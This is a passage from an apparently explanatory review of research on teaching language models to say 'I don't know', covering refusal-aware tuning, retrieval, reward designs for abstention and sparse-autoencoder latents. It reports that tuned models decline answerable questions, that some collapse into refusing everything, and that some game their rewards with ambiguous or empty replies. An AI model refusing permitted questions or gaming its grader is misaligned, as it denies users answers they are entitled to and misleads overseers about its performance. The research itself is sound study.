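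| Training examples | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection, labels from one answer (R-Tuning) | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Random selection, labels from the probe | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Farthest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.6 | 61.6 |

Distance clearly matters, but the effect is modest. Training on the nearest quarter of questions, the worst examples the probe could find, lowers the TriviaQA score by only 4.4 points compared with training on the farthest quarter. The filter based on ten sampled answers needs no probe and achieves nearly half of GeoDe's gain over R-Tuning. Stricter selection eventually stops helping. The score fell to 68.1 when training used only the farthest 6% of questions, which An and colleagues attribute to too little training data.

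With Llama3-8B-Instruct, GeoDe scored about 5 points higher than R-Tuning on each of three new datasets, but with Qwen3-8B it scored only 0.5 to 2.9 points higher on those datasets. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it scored slightly lower than R-Tuning on Natural Questions.

### When the prompt includes documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. A model tuned without documents may then misjudge what it can answer. In one of An and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B was asked where the Latin language originated. The probe's estimate of the chance that the model knew the answer was 61%. The estimate fell to 46% after a passage that contained the expected answer (Italic languages), then rose to 72% after a distracting passage about late Latin, and the model answered "River Tiber".

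Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* Qwen2.5-7B declined none of the questions it knew the answers to when it was given no documents, but declined 36% of them when the prompt included ten irrelevant documents.

They then compared R-Tuning with in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents into the training examples. One version used only irrelevant documents and trained the model to answer known questions correctly and say "I don't know" to unknown ones. Another used only relevant documents and trained the model to answer every question. The shares below are calculated from the published figures.

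| Tuning | Known questions declined, irrelevant documents | Unknown questions declined, irrelevant documents | Correct answers, irrelevant documents | Wrong answers, irrelevant documents | Correct answers, one relevant document among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 37% | 11% | 53% | 86% |
| R-Tuning | 68% | 76% | 8% | 20% | 79% |
| In-context, irrelevant documents | 27% | 58% | 33% | 24% | 64% |
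| In-context, relevant documents | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 83% |

When given irrelevant documents, the R-Tuned model declined questions it could answer nearly as often as questions it couldn't. It avoided many false answers, but mostly by declining more questions of both kinds. Training with irrelevant documents made the model much more selective about which questions it declined, probably because the training examples paired such documents with both answers and abstentions, so their presence was no longer a cue to decline.

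But when one document did contain the answer, the improved model still declined 23% of questions, and its correct answers fell from 86% to 64%. Its training had never rewarded it for using a document. The model trained on relevant documents avoided most of this loss, but it never declined a question, even when every document was irrelevant.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a procedure that decides outside the model whether to decline. It compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to judge whether the model should rely on its own knowledge, and considers declining only if neither that knowledge nor the documents seem sufficient. When the documents were irrelevant, the model trained on such documents had an over-abstention rate of 18% with this procedure, compared with 46% with a single uncertainty threshold. The share of replies that were either correct answers or proper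 abstentions rose from 67% to 73%. Comparing uncertainty with and without the documents evidently provided usable information about the model's knowledge that the prompt with documents alone did not.

### Noisy labels or missing information

A gray zone could have two causes. The labels may be wrong, for example because a lucky guess put a question in the known set. Or the model's activations may not contain the information needed to tell known questions from unknown ones, even if the labels are right.

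Suppose 100 questions produce almost identical activations, and the model would answer 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. If the mixture comes from bad labels, cleaning them should reveal a pattern that lets the model answer the 60 and decline the 40. If the activations really are the same, even perfect labels will mark some questions for answering and others for declining, with no difference in activations to separate them. The model can then only answer all 100 or decline some at random, losing an average of 1.5 correct answers for each wrong one it avoids. Better data could change how often the model declines these questions, but it could not help the model choose which ones to decline.

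Noisy labels or missing information could explain both the static conflict and the gray zone. A probe is by construction least certain near its own boundary, and An and colleagues labelled each question from a single answer. To test which explanation is right, researchers could sample each gray-zone question many times, keep those with consistent results, and train a new probe on them. The new probe should classify these questions well if noisy labels are the problem, but its AUROC should stay close to 0.6 if information is missing.

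Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that models do seem to lack the relevant information when they make some errors. Errors about an obscure person, for example, usually don't come from a strong association between the person and the wrong answer. By contrast, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city, and the same association helps it answer correctly that he studied there.

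Cheang and colleagues sorted the two kinds of error by blocking the model's attention to the person's name and measuring how much its prediction changed. They called an error associated if the change exceeded the average for correct answers. With LLaMA-3-8B, this gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. A probe on the last token's activations separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. Part of that difference follows from the sorting rule, because associated errors were selected for depending on the name as strongly as correct answers do.

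They then tuned the model to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those with unassociated errors, 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It could not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Even when trained directly on associated errors, it declined only 33% of them, so the lack of suitable examples was not the main obstacle.

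Better training could still recover some of the lost correct answers. If the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.93 means it could catch 82% of unassociated errors while rejecting about 12% of correct answers. The tuned model declined more than twice that share of correct answers, so it made poor use of the information in its activations.

*GRAIT* suggests why tuning makes models decline questions they could answer. The paper estimates how much a training step on one "I don't know" example makes the model abstain on other questions. Across the MMLU examples, the effects on unknown and known questions had a correlation of 0.886, so the examples that best teach a model to abstain also tend to cause the most over-abstention. Giving more weight to examples with a larger gap between the two effects recovered only 0.8 percentage points of correct answers on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.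 The paper concludes that over-abstention "can only be alleviated", and An and colleagues also expect some to remain.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) provides similar evidence from questions about the video game *Minecraft*, including 300 about features added after the date of the documents supplied. A model with 3 billion parameters admitted that it lacked the answer to 36% of these 300 questions before it was tuned to abstain, and to 89% afterwards. But the tuned model, Trust-Align 3B, attempted only 44% of the answerable questions. It and two other models tuned to abstain did no better than the best trade-offs among 40 configurations of other models.

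## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention

Refusal-aware tuning relies on labels, set in advance, for which questions a model should decline. Reinforcement learning does not need these labels. The model answers a question, a grader scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whether the model learns to abstain depends on the score for "I don't know", which in most training is the same as the score for a wrong answer.

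### What training for correct answers does to abstention

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reward only correct results. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this affects abstention. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact or making a condition vague. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The altered version omits the fact that the list starts at 1. A model trained only for correct answers assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

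Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems. After training for correct answers, it declined 8%, and three other small models declined at most 1%. Shi and colleagues call this drop the "hallucination tax."

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those. The table compares models trained with and without these replacements. AMC is a set of 40 competition problems. For SelfAware, the table includes only the unanswerable questions.

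| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | SelfAware questions declined | Correct on school maths (GSM8K) | Correct on AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

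The reward may explain part of the lost accuracy. On an answerable problem, declining and answering wrongly both earn nothing. A model that can't tell whether a hard problem is answerable therefore earns the most by declining whenever the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds its chance of being right. The more unanswerable problems in training, the more often declining is the better choice. When they made up half of the training data, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

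Shi and colleagues take the SelfAware results as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they didn't test the models on answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to decline every non-mathematical question would have done just as well.

In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results for models trained by other developers. Reasoning fine-tuning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it concentrates on. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, but the researchers did not think it fixed the models' inability to reason about uncertainty.

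### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Most of the methods that try to restore abstention use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model answers the question several times, often eight.
2. A grader, usually another language model, gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*: (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
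4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far the model can move in one step.

In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues use GRPO with a ternary reward that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compare it with a binary reward that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

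Suppose the model answers a question eight times, giving seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under the binary reward, all eight score −1. Every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Under the ternary reward, the abstention scores 0 instead, so the average is −7/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The abstention is 7/8 above the average, so its advantage is 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65. Each wrong answer is 1/8 below the average, so its advantage is about −0.38.

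The size of the abstention reward makes no difference in this group. If an abstention earns *d* more than an error, it is 7*d*/8 above the average, each error is *d*/8 below it, and the standard deviation is √7 × *d*/8. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels *d*, leaving √7 (2.65) for the abstention and −1/√7 (−0.38) for each error. A reward of −0.99 for abstaining therefore pushes the model toward "I don't know" as strongly as a reward of +1.

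The size of the abstention reward matters when the group also contains a correct answer. An abstention then gets a positive advantage only if its reward is above the average reward of the attempted answers. With two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, that average is −0.43, so an abstention reward of 0 encourages abstaining and −0.5 discourages it.

Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore override the developer's chosen threshold. If an abstention earns a reward of −0.9, the model should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right, so it should answer a question it gets right 10% of the time. But if seven of the eight samples are attempts, there is a 48% chance that all seven are wrong, which gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65. If exactly one attempt is right, the abstention's advantage is only −0.25. Averaged over all possible outcomes of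 the seven attempts, its advantage is about +1.1, which trains the model to decline. Without the division, the average would be about −0.09, which would correctly discourage declining.

### TruthRL's results

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets, two of which, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, require combining several facts. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answering from memory, got right, got wrong and declined. The last two columns compare the ternary reward with the binary one.

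| Test | Before training | Binary reward | Ternary reward | Correct answers given up per wrong answer removed | The same, declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (trained on) | 40 / 45 / 15 | 43 / 57 / 0 | 39 / 16 / 45 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Natural Questions | 44 / 49 / 7 | 47 / 53 / 0 | 44 / 31 / 25 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA | 34 / 54 / 12 | 40 / 60 / 0 | 33 / 19 / 48 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
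| MuSiQue | 11 / 65 / 25 | 16 / 84 / 0 | 8 / 16 / 76 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Compared with the untrained model, TruthRL removed most wrong answers on three of the four tests and lost at most 2.3 points of correct ones. This comparison understates how many correct answers are lost to abstention, because reinforcement learning also makes the model better at answering, as the binary column shows. The binary model is therefore the fairer baseline. Even compared with that model, TruthRL chose which questions to decline far better than chance, although its advantage was smaller on MuSiQue. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became more cautious. On CRAG, training reduced its correct answers from 31% to 25% and its wrong answers from 48% to 9%.

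The behaviour also carried over to mathematics better than R-Tuning's. On GSM8K, the model trained with TruthRL answered 85% of questions correctly and 13% wrongly, and declined 3%. The R-Tuned model declined 91%, although the original model had answered 83% correctly. TruthRL also reduced wrong answers in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. With search results in the prompt, the model's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 26% to 17%, while its correct answers fell by less than a percentage point.

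Learning from fresh answers seems to help reduce errors. When Llama-3.1-8B answered CRAG questions using search results, 44% of its answers were wrong after direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of answer pairs, about the same as before training, compared with 19% after TruthRL. Refreshing the pairs between rounds of preference optimisation lowered the figure to 30% by the third round, but it rose again in the fourth.

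Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward in this setting:

| Abstention reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 0 | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| +0.5 | 51% | 16% | 34% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but they score models by correct minus wrong answers, which values each outcome exactly as that reward does. If the score gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would beat the one trained with 0 by 51.6 points to 49.2. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 lost about 0.15 correct answers for each wrong answer removed, and raising it from 0 to +0.5 lost 1.7. The larger reward makes sense only for someone willing to give up 1.7 correct answers to avoid one wrong answer.

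### Training that ends in constant abstention

*KARL* (2026) reports a much worse outcome with the same ternary reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on Natural Questions in batches of 64, soon declined every question. Once all eight answers in a group are "I don't know", they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model can't recover.

The paper calls this the "abstention trap" and traces it to groups like the one above, which contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. In these groups, any abstention reward higher than the error reward pushes the model toward abstaining. Early in training, they were the most common type of group that affects abstention.

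TruthRL's experiments include a similar collapse. In one, Wei and colleagues graded answers with a simple rule instead of a language model. The published scores imply that the model trained this way declined about 96% of questions and got none right. A rule that compares text with a reference answer can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. If this happens to every correct answer in a group, the algorithm treats the group as having none, which would push the model toward abstention.

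The two papers therefore contradict each other less than they first appear to. The ternary reward can work, but the result depends on how often correct answers appear in the groups and whether the grader recognises them. The studies also differ in training data, and *KARL* limited answers to 64 tokens with no reasoning beforehand. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. Larger batches reduced the problem in *KARL*'s tests, and the ternary models in its main comparison did not collapse completely. Llama declined 54% of Natural Questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 83%. Qwen had declined more from the start (33% against Llama's 6%), so there were more abstentions to reinforce.

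Training can also get stuck at the opposite extreme. If a model never says "I don't know", no group contains an abstention to reward. *KARL* trained Llama with only a binary reward and then switched to one that favoured abstention, but the model still never abstained.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

*KARL*'s remedy is to use the group of eight answers to judge whether the model knows the answer. If at least one is correct, the question counts as answerable, and abstaining earns −1, the same as an error. If none is correct, abstaining earns +1 and an error still earns −1. The algorithm repeats this judgement for each new group. *TruthRL* had tried a similar reward based on labels fixed before training, but it did not improve on the plain ternary reward.

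In groups without a correct answer, the new reward produces the same advantages as the old one because the size of the gap between rewards cancels out. The new reward therefore changed little by itself. With it, Llama answered 36% of Natural Questions correctly and 14% wrongly, compared with 35% and 12% under the ternary reward. Most of the improvement came from the training schedule. In the first stage, half of the questions use a binary reward, under which groups with no correct answer provide no training signal, so the model can get better at answering before training pushes it mainly toward abstaining. The other half use the new reward so that the model continues to abstain sometimes. The final stage uses the new reward for every question.

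The table gives the percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers for Llama. BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

| Test | Before training | Binary | Ternary | KARL | Extra correct answers per extra wrong answer, KARL against ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (trained on) | 39 / 55 / 6 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 35 / 12 / 54 | 43 / 17 / 41 | 1.5 |
| TriviaQA | 72 / 27 / 1 | 77 / 23 / 0 | 61 / 6 / 32 | 68 / 9 / 24 | 2.8 |
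| BioASQ | 56 / 44 / 0 | 66 / 34 / 0 | 39 / 4 / 57 | 58 / 10 / 33 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82 / 18 / 0 | 82 / 18 / 0 | 72 / 10 / 18 | 80 / 11 / 9 | 9.0 |

The paper stresses that KARL reduced wrong answers on Natural Questions by 39 points while increasing correct answers by 4 points. Compared with binary training, however, KARL reduced wrong answers by 27 points and correct answers by 14, a loss of about 0.5 correct answers for each wrong answer avoided. Declining questions at random would have lost 1.3 correct answers for each wrong answer avoided.

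KARL produces more correct answers than the fixed ternary reward but also more wrong ones, so the choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. On Natural Questions, Llama does better with KARL if that penalty is less than 1.5 times the credit for a correct answer. For Qwen the break-even point is 0.75, so the ternary reward does better at TruthRL's penalty of 1. The case for KARL is stronger out of domain, and on ARC-Challenge it recovered nearly all the lost correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones.

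Some of this tendency to answer comes from the rule that a question counts as answerable if at least one answer in a group of eight is correct. A question that the model gets right only 8% of the time has about an even chance of meeting that standard. With groups of four, correct answers turned up less often, and the model declined 57% of questions. The training questions also need to be hard enough. When Llama trained on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it declined 0.5% of Natural Questions and got 51% wrong.

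The trained model can also exploit the grader. When a language model alone graded replies as correct, wrong or abstentions, the trained model learned to write ambiguous replies that counted as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they did not. *KARL* therefore searches each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" before passing it to the grader.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the advantage instead of the reward. They calculate *p*, the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct, and argue that an abstention should be worth 1 − 2*p*. It would earn +1 if every attempt failed and −1 if every attempt succeeded.

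Putting 1 − 2*p* directly into the abstention reward can reduce the advantage of a rare correct answer. In a group with one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention reward rises from 0 to 0.71. This raises the group's average reward and spread, so the correct answer's advantage falls from 2.33 to 1.90. In a test of this version, average accuracy on AbstentionBench dropped by 0.8 points. TIAR avoids the problem by calculating the ordinary ternary advantages first, then adding 1 − 2*p* only to the abstention's advantage.

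However, this does not change the threshold for abstaining. The ternary reward already favours abstention when fewer than half of the attempts are correct, and 1 − 2*p* is positive in the same cases, so TIAR only strengthens an existing incentive. In a group with seven errors and one abstention, it raises the abstention's advantage from 2.65 to 3.65, even though *KARL* attributes the collapse to such groups.

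Pan and colleagues trained on 656 questions for 20 steps and did not report a collapse, but the gains were small. They measured abstention by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified. TIAR scored higher than TruthRL on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 datasets and subsets. On the benchmark's unanswerable word problems, Llama declined 64% with TIAR and 66% with TruthRL. Its accuracy on questions with reference answers was 92% with TIAR and 90% with TruthRL.

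Each setting had only one training run, and chance variation may be larger than the effect. Accuracy on a set of questions about facts that change was 54% with no adjustment, 37% at a strength of 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. A real effect would be unlikely to produce a sharp dip at one weak setting.

### Varying the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried to control how cautious two small models were by varying the reward for abstaining. They used MedMCQA, a dataset of multiple-choice medical exam questions. A correct answer always earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Their test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

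| Abstention reward | Confidence needed to answer | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The size of the reward matters a lot here, probably because the questions are multiple choice. Seven random guesses among four options include at least one correct answer 87% of the time, so groups with no correct answer are much rarer than on open-ended questions.

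Granite went from declining 7% of questions to all of them within a narrow range of rewards for abstaining. Before training, it got 47% of the questions right, so if it can't tell which ones, declining everything is its best policy once abstaining earns 0 or more. Its behavior therefore need not be the trap that *KARL* describes. Qwen started at 68% and could evidently tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones. Between rewards of −0.25 and +0.3, it lost about 0.5 correct answers for each wrong answer it avoided, compared with 1.8 for random declining.

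At first, the abstention reward did not teach Granite to decline open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, the model said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them, too rarely for the algorithm to reinforce. With an abstention reward of −0.25, it got 66% right and 34% wrong and declined none.

Jha and colleagues then taught the model to abstain by fine-tuning it on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. They describe this as halving the wrong answers for a loss of about 10 points of accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, correct answers fell by 31 points and wrong answers by 8. Declining questions at random would have removed as many wrong answers while losing about half as many correct ones.

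### Rewarding accurate confidence

All these rewards build a threshold into the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model to answer every question and state its confidence instead, so that a user can choose the cut-off afterwards. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome *c*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

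reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

A correct answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. A wrong answer receives −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence.

Honesty pays best under this rule. If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

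The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so stating any other confidence lowers the average reward. A model with a 70% chance of being right receives an average of 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%. When *q* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are needed. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which earns the best possible score. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but its penalty for confident errors has no limit. With this score in the reward, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In a toy prediction task, a model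 trained this way gave an invalid answer almost every time. This did not happen with the same reward on HotpotQA.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some with key paragraphs missing, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

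| Training | HotpotQA: correct / wrong | AUROC | Calibration error | Other datasets: correct / wrong | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / 60 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53 / 47 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63 / 37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 54 / 46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62 / 38 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56 / 44 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

These models decline questions only after a user sets a cut-off for their stated confidence. Training for correctness alone left that confidence no better than chance at identifying errors, so no cut-off would help. RLCR made it informative but lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

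Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error, which is TruthRL's reward on a different scale. This model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61 on HotpotQA and 0.59 elsewhere, making it less informative than RLCR's. But they told the model never to abstain during the test, so the comparison doesn't measure how well it chooses which questions to decline.

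An AUROC of 0.69 is still modest. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that removes half of the wrong answers on HotpotQA would also remove about 24% of the correct ones. It would remove roughly 0.8 correct answers for each wrong one, half as many as declining at random. TruthRL did better on HotpotQA with search results, where its Qwen model gave 73% fewer wrong answers and 26% fewer correct ones than the binary version. The two studies used different documents, graders and starting models, so the comparison only weakly suggests that training a model directly on when to decline makes it more selective.

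RLCR's flexibility also depends on how closely the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On HotpotQA the gap was 3 percentage points on average, so a user's cut-off of 75% would work roughly as intended. On the other datasets the gap was 21 points, and a user would first have to check the model's confidence against questions with known answers.

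## Internal signals of knowing and not knowing

Training can teach a model to decline the right questions only if its activations differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Researchers have looked for such differences by training probes on activations, and by breaking activations into simpler parts to see whether any part tracks what the model knows.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

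A single number in the residual stream rarely has a clear meaning. Models seem to represent many more properties than the stream has numbers, so each property is spread over many numbers and each number takes part in many properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts an activation into a long list of values called latents, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few that are active:

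rebuilt activation = constant vector + sum of (latent value × latent direction)

Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, gives each latent a learned threshold. If the threshold is 2, an input of 1.9 becomes 0 and an input of 2.1 stays at 2.1. Training minimises

squared error of the rebuilt activation + λ × number of active latents

A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the copy less accurate. Researchers don't choose in advance which properties the latents track. They work out what a latent tracks afterwards by checking which texts activate it, and their interpretation can be wrong. Each latent has its own direction, which they can also use for steering, just as they would use a difference in means.

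### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used Gemma Scope to look for latents that track whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They took 34,734 entities of four types from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

| Type | Entities | Facts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
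| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, length, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year, genre |

Ferrando and colleagues had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. These labels are rough, and they apply to whole entities rather than single questions. A film counts as known even if the model gets only its genre and release date right and gets its director, screenwriter, length and cast wrong, and the two correct answers could be lucky guesses. The researchers accepted some mislabelling because they wanted only a reasonable separation between known and unknown entities.

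They then recorded every latent's value at the last token of each entity's name and calculated a separation score:

score for unknown = share of unknown entities that activate the latent − share of known entities that do

If a latent is active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, its unknown-entity score for players is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The known-entity score reverses the subtraction. If the same latent scores 0.7 for cities, 0.6 for films and 0.3 for songs, its lowest score is 0.3. The researchers chose the latent whose lowest score was highest, which favours one that works fairly well for all four types over one that works perfectly for players alone. They excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens.

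In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and levelled off. The latents that worked across all four types were also in the middle layers. The chosen "known" latent was active on "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" latent was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both latents also responded to types of entity not used to select them, such as companies, landmarks and places in fantasy worlds.

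Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents simply track how predictable a word is, since an altered title is odd as text. They compared the latents' values with the model's predicted probability for each token in a large collection of web text. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.000 for the unknown latent and 0.067 for the known one, which they call negligible.

That conclusion is safer for the unknown latent than for the known one. The known latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a latent that is almost always zero can't correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. If it were either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean it fires on tokens whose probability is nearly one standard deviation above average. Predictability may therefore explain part of what the known latent tracks.

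The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Known latent active | Unknown latent active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction for every model, but in both Gemma models the unknown latent did not activate on almost half of the songs. Some titles may have appeared in the training data, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, and many songs share a title with an older song or a common phrase.

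### Editing the latents

The latents came from Gemma's base model, which had only been pretrained. Ferrando and colleagues tested them on the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and steered at the last token of each entity's name and at the tokens that end the user's message.

Adding the unknown latent's direction made the model decline nearly every question, while adding the known latent's direction reduced abstention only slightly. Adding the known direction also caused at least one clear hallucination. The unedited model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but the steered model made up an answer.

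The main test used steering strengths between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. In one example from the paper, the model was asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. Without steering, it answered Berlin. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player, although the players in the dataset play basketball.

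The researchers also removed the unknown latent's direction from the model. In every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part of each row that points along that direction, so no layer could write to it, and abstention fell sharply. This is better evidence than the steering test that the model uses the direction, because it removes a signal instead of adding one much stronger than normal. However, it could also have removed other information that lies along the same direction. Che and Li (2026) later found in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that setting either latent to a value from its natural range barely changed abstention.

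The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already declined most questions about unknown entities, so Ferrando and colleagues added 100 questions about known entities. Steering with the unknown latent raised abstention and removing its direction lowered it, but steering with the known latent did not make Llama decline less often.

For Gemma, the study counted abstentions only on questions about unknown entities, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the edit would prevent. The number could be high, since in one example the same edit made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

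### How the latents affect the recall of facts

Earlier research found that models recall a fact about an entity in two stages. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between tokens, first gather the whole name at its last token. Later heads copy the requested fact from that token to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.

Ferrando and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma by copying activations from a prompt about a known entity into one about an unknown entity and measuring how much this restored the first prompt's answer. Two attention heads, in layers 18 and 20, mattered for all four entity types. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the other promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both attend much more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones.

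Steering with the unknown latent's direction made the heads attend less to the name, even when the entity was known, and steering with the known latent's direction made them attend more. A strength of 100 was enough for this, at most a quarter of what the abstention test used. The researchers compared each chosen latent with ten random ones. The unknown latent reduced attention significantly more than nine of them in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B it exceeded only one, although the second-best unknown latent exceeded nine.

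This leaves two explanations for why steering produces abstention. The unknown latent may act as a signal that causes the rest of the model to decline. Or it may block recall of the fact, so the model declines because it has no answer to give.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, and it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the unknown latent weakened this preference for known entities, but steering with the known latent had only a slight effect for unknown ones. The model's statements about its own knowledge therefore depend only weakly on these latents, or are strongly biased toward "yes".

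### Declining as the default

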